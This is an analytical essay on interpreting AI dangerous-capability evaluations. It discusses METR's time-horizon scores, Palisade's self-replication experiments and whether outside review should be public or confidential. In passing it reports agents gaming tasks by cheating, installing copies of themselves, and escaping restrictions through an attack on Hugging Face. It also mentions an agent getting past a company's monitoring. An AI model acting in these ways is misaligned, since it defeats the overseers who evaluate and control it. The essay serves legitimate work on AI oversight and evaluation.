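The six months covered by METR's projection ended in May 2026. A month later, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and measured a time horizon of 11.3 hours under its usual rule for cheating. That is below the projected upper limit of 13 hours and 25 minutes, but METR did not consider the figure robust. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reported that counting cheating as success raised the figure above 270 hours. The same choice changed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon by only about an hour.

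METR had also changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. If the forecast rose by the same proportion, its upper limit would be about 21 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was therefore well within the forecast under the usual rule but far outside it under the other treatments of cheating, so the evidence does not establish whether the forecast held.

Results on a direct test of copying changed much more clearly. Wizwand's *Autonomous replication on target-1 (citrusdrop) API model runs*, a table of results matching Palisade's experiment, includes GPT-5.1, a close relative of the model METR tested. GPT-5.1 installed no working copies on the weakly defended server in the 85 runs it did not refuse, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 3.5 percent. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, within the period METR's forecast covered, succeeded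 in a third of such runs.

This does not contradict METR's conclusion. METR had predicted that agents would be unable to acquire, maintain and defend resources, and Palisade's agents did not have to pay for anything or resist removal. When METR assessed companies in February and March 2026, it found that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them robust. The published evidence from the six months contains no case of an OpenAI agent sustaining itself independently. The attack on Hugging Face came two months after the conclusion expired.

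The central judgement about replication therefore seems to have held, although nobody tested it directly. The report was less useful for warning readers which parts of replication would become easier. A reader who took "unlikely to replicate" to mean that agents would still be unable to install copies of a model would have been wrong within months.

### Questions to ask of any report

The same questions apply to most reports, including those on replication experiments and on whole companies.

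| Question | Answer for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|
| Which version did the evaluators test? | Mostly the final checkpoint, with some runs on an earlier one |
| Which threat did they assess? | Rogue replication and a rapid speed-up of AI research; METR excluded misuse, alignment and general sabotage |
| What did the test make easy? | The tasks were self-contained software problems, with no security team working against the agent |
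| How hard did the evaluators try to get a high score? | Up to 32 million tokens per attempt and several scaffolds; METR reported no further training of the model |
| What did someone withhold? | Details of OpenAI's assurances and confidential information supporting the 20-hour limit |
| Who could block publication? | OpenAI, where conclusions depended on non-public information |
| What would change the conclusion? | False assurances, faster progress than the trend, or evidence that replication needs only short tasks |

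A reader should look first at what the test made easy if the agent succeeded, and at how hard the evaluators tried if it failed. For example, METR found that tokens beyond 5 million per attempt made only a modest difference for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and that OpenAI's own scaffold seemed to perform worse than METR's. These checks make it less likely that a larger budget or an obvious change of scaffold would have reversed the result.

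Some reports make these questions easy to answer. Jurkovic and colleagues disclose Anthropic's veto and the limits of their access near the beginning of their review, and METR opens its November assessment of Anthropic with a summary of the redactions. If a report lacks this information, an official can ask the evaluator for it without asking to see any secrets.

Officials should also ask when a conclusion expires. OpenAI plans to decide every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating, and may do so sooner if a model's risks change. An evaluator could similarly give a date after which nobody should rely on a finding that a model lacks a capability, and list events that would make the finding unreliable sooner, such as a better scaffold or the release of the model's weights.

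### Two common misreadings

A model that passes a good test for one danger can still be dangerous in other ways. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed a low risk through two particular routes. At the same time, OpenAI was treating the model as High in biology, a separate danger, and applying the safeguards it used for GPT-5.

The word "passed" also causes confusion. A journalist may use it to mean that evaluators found nothing alarming, but in a test of dangerous abilities an agent passes a task by completing it, so a model that passes every replication task is a reason for concern. A more accurate summary would name the version, the threat and the conditions: "This version did not complete these replication tasks under these conditions, and the evaluators expect that to remain true until May."

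A model that copies itself in a laboratory has shown that it can do so under those conditions, but this doesn't show that it is out of control. In Palisade's experiment, the researchers chose the machines, planted their flaws and could shut them down. To show that an agent was out of control, investigators would need evidence that it was running somewhere without permission and that the people responsible could not readily stop it.

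An agent can also escape some of its restrictions without copying itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

A laboratory demonstration should still affect policy because it shows what someone might do with stolen or published weights. That strengthens the case for protecting unreleased weights and for testing open-weight models before release. Reports of unexplained copies on other people's machines would justify an emergency search for rogue agents, but a demonstration by itself would not.

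### Public evidence and confidential review

Several companies and researchers have proposed that outside evaluators verify safety cases or audit companies' compliance with their policies. Cotra argued in September 2026 that these proposals are premature. A verifier needs a precise claim and an accepted way to check it, and neither exists for loss-of-control risk. For example, an auditor can't verify a company's claim that its monitoring is adequate until people agree on what the monitoring must catch and how often it may fail.

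Cotra wants outside investigators to behave more like scientists. They would propose explanations, look for new ways to test them and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could judge the interpretation for themselves.

She gives three reasons for making the evidence public. Competing companies could learn from one another's safety work in enough detail to repeat it, which legal and social barriers make difficult in private. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from rapid development, could help write standards. Readers could also tell careful evaluators from lenient ones, so a company would benefit less from choosing an evaluator likely to be friendly.

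Cotra's third reason also applies to METR, where she works. METR would benefit from more demand for outside investigations, but it would also expose its own work to criticism. She acknowledges that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was not fully transparent, since METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

The argument for confidential review by governments is that some evidence should not be published. A detailed account of how an agent got past a company's monitoring could help attackers before the company fixed it. Information about training methods could help competitors build more capable models sooner, which is the reason Anthropic gave for many of its redactions. Governments already have a similar role in other fields. For example, OpenAI accepts that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting, and plans to consult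 the US government about them.

Governments could also obtain evidence that a company would never give an evaluator voluntarily, if legislators gave them the power to demand it. They could compare several companies without revealing one company's secrets to another. And they could act before a release, whereas scientific debate over published evidence might take months.

But confidential review would do little to create the shared methods that Cotra wants. Officials may lack the expertise to interpret the evidence, or may have political reasons to approve a model from a domestic company. If they publish only a verdict, outsiders have to trust the government instead of the company or the evaluator.

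Confidential review can help an official decide whether a particular model should go ahead this month, while public evidence is more important for deciding what every company should have to show. A government reviewer could also publish its methods, describe the kinds of evidence it saw and state which conclusions depended on secret material.

In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, METR used confidential information from OpenAI to support the 20-hour limit in its time-horizon forecast. A government reviewer could have checked that information without releasing it. But whether an agent with a 20-hour horizon could sustain a rogue operation is a scientific question, and other researchers can help answer it only if they can see the evidence.
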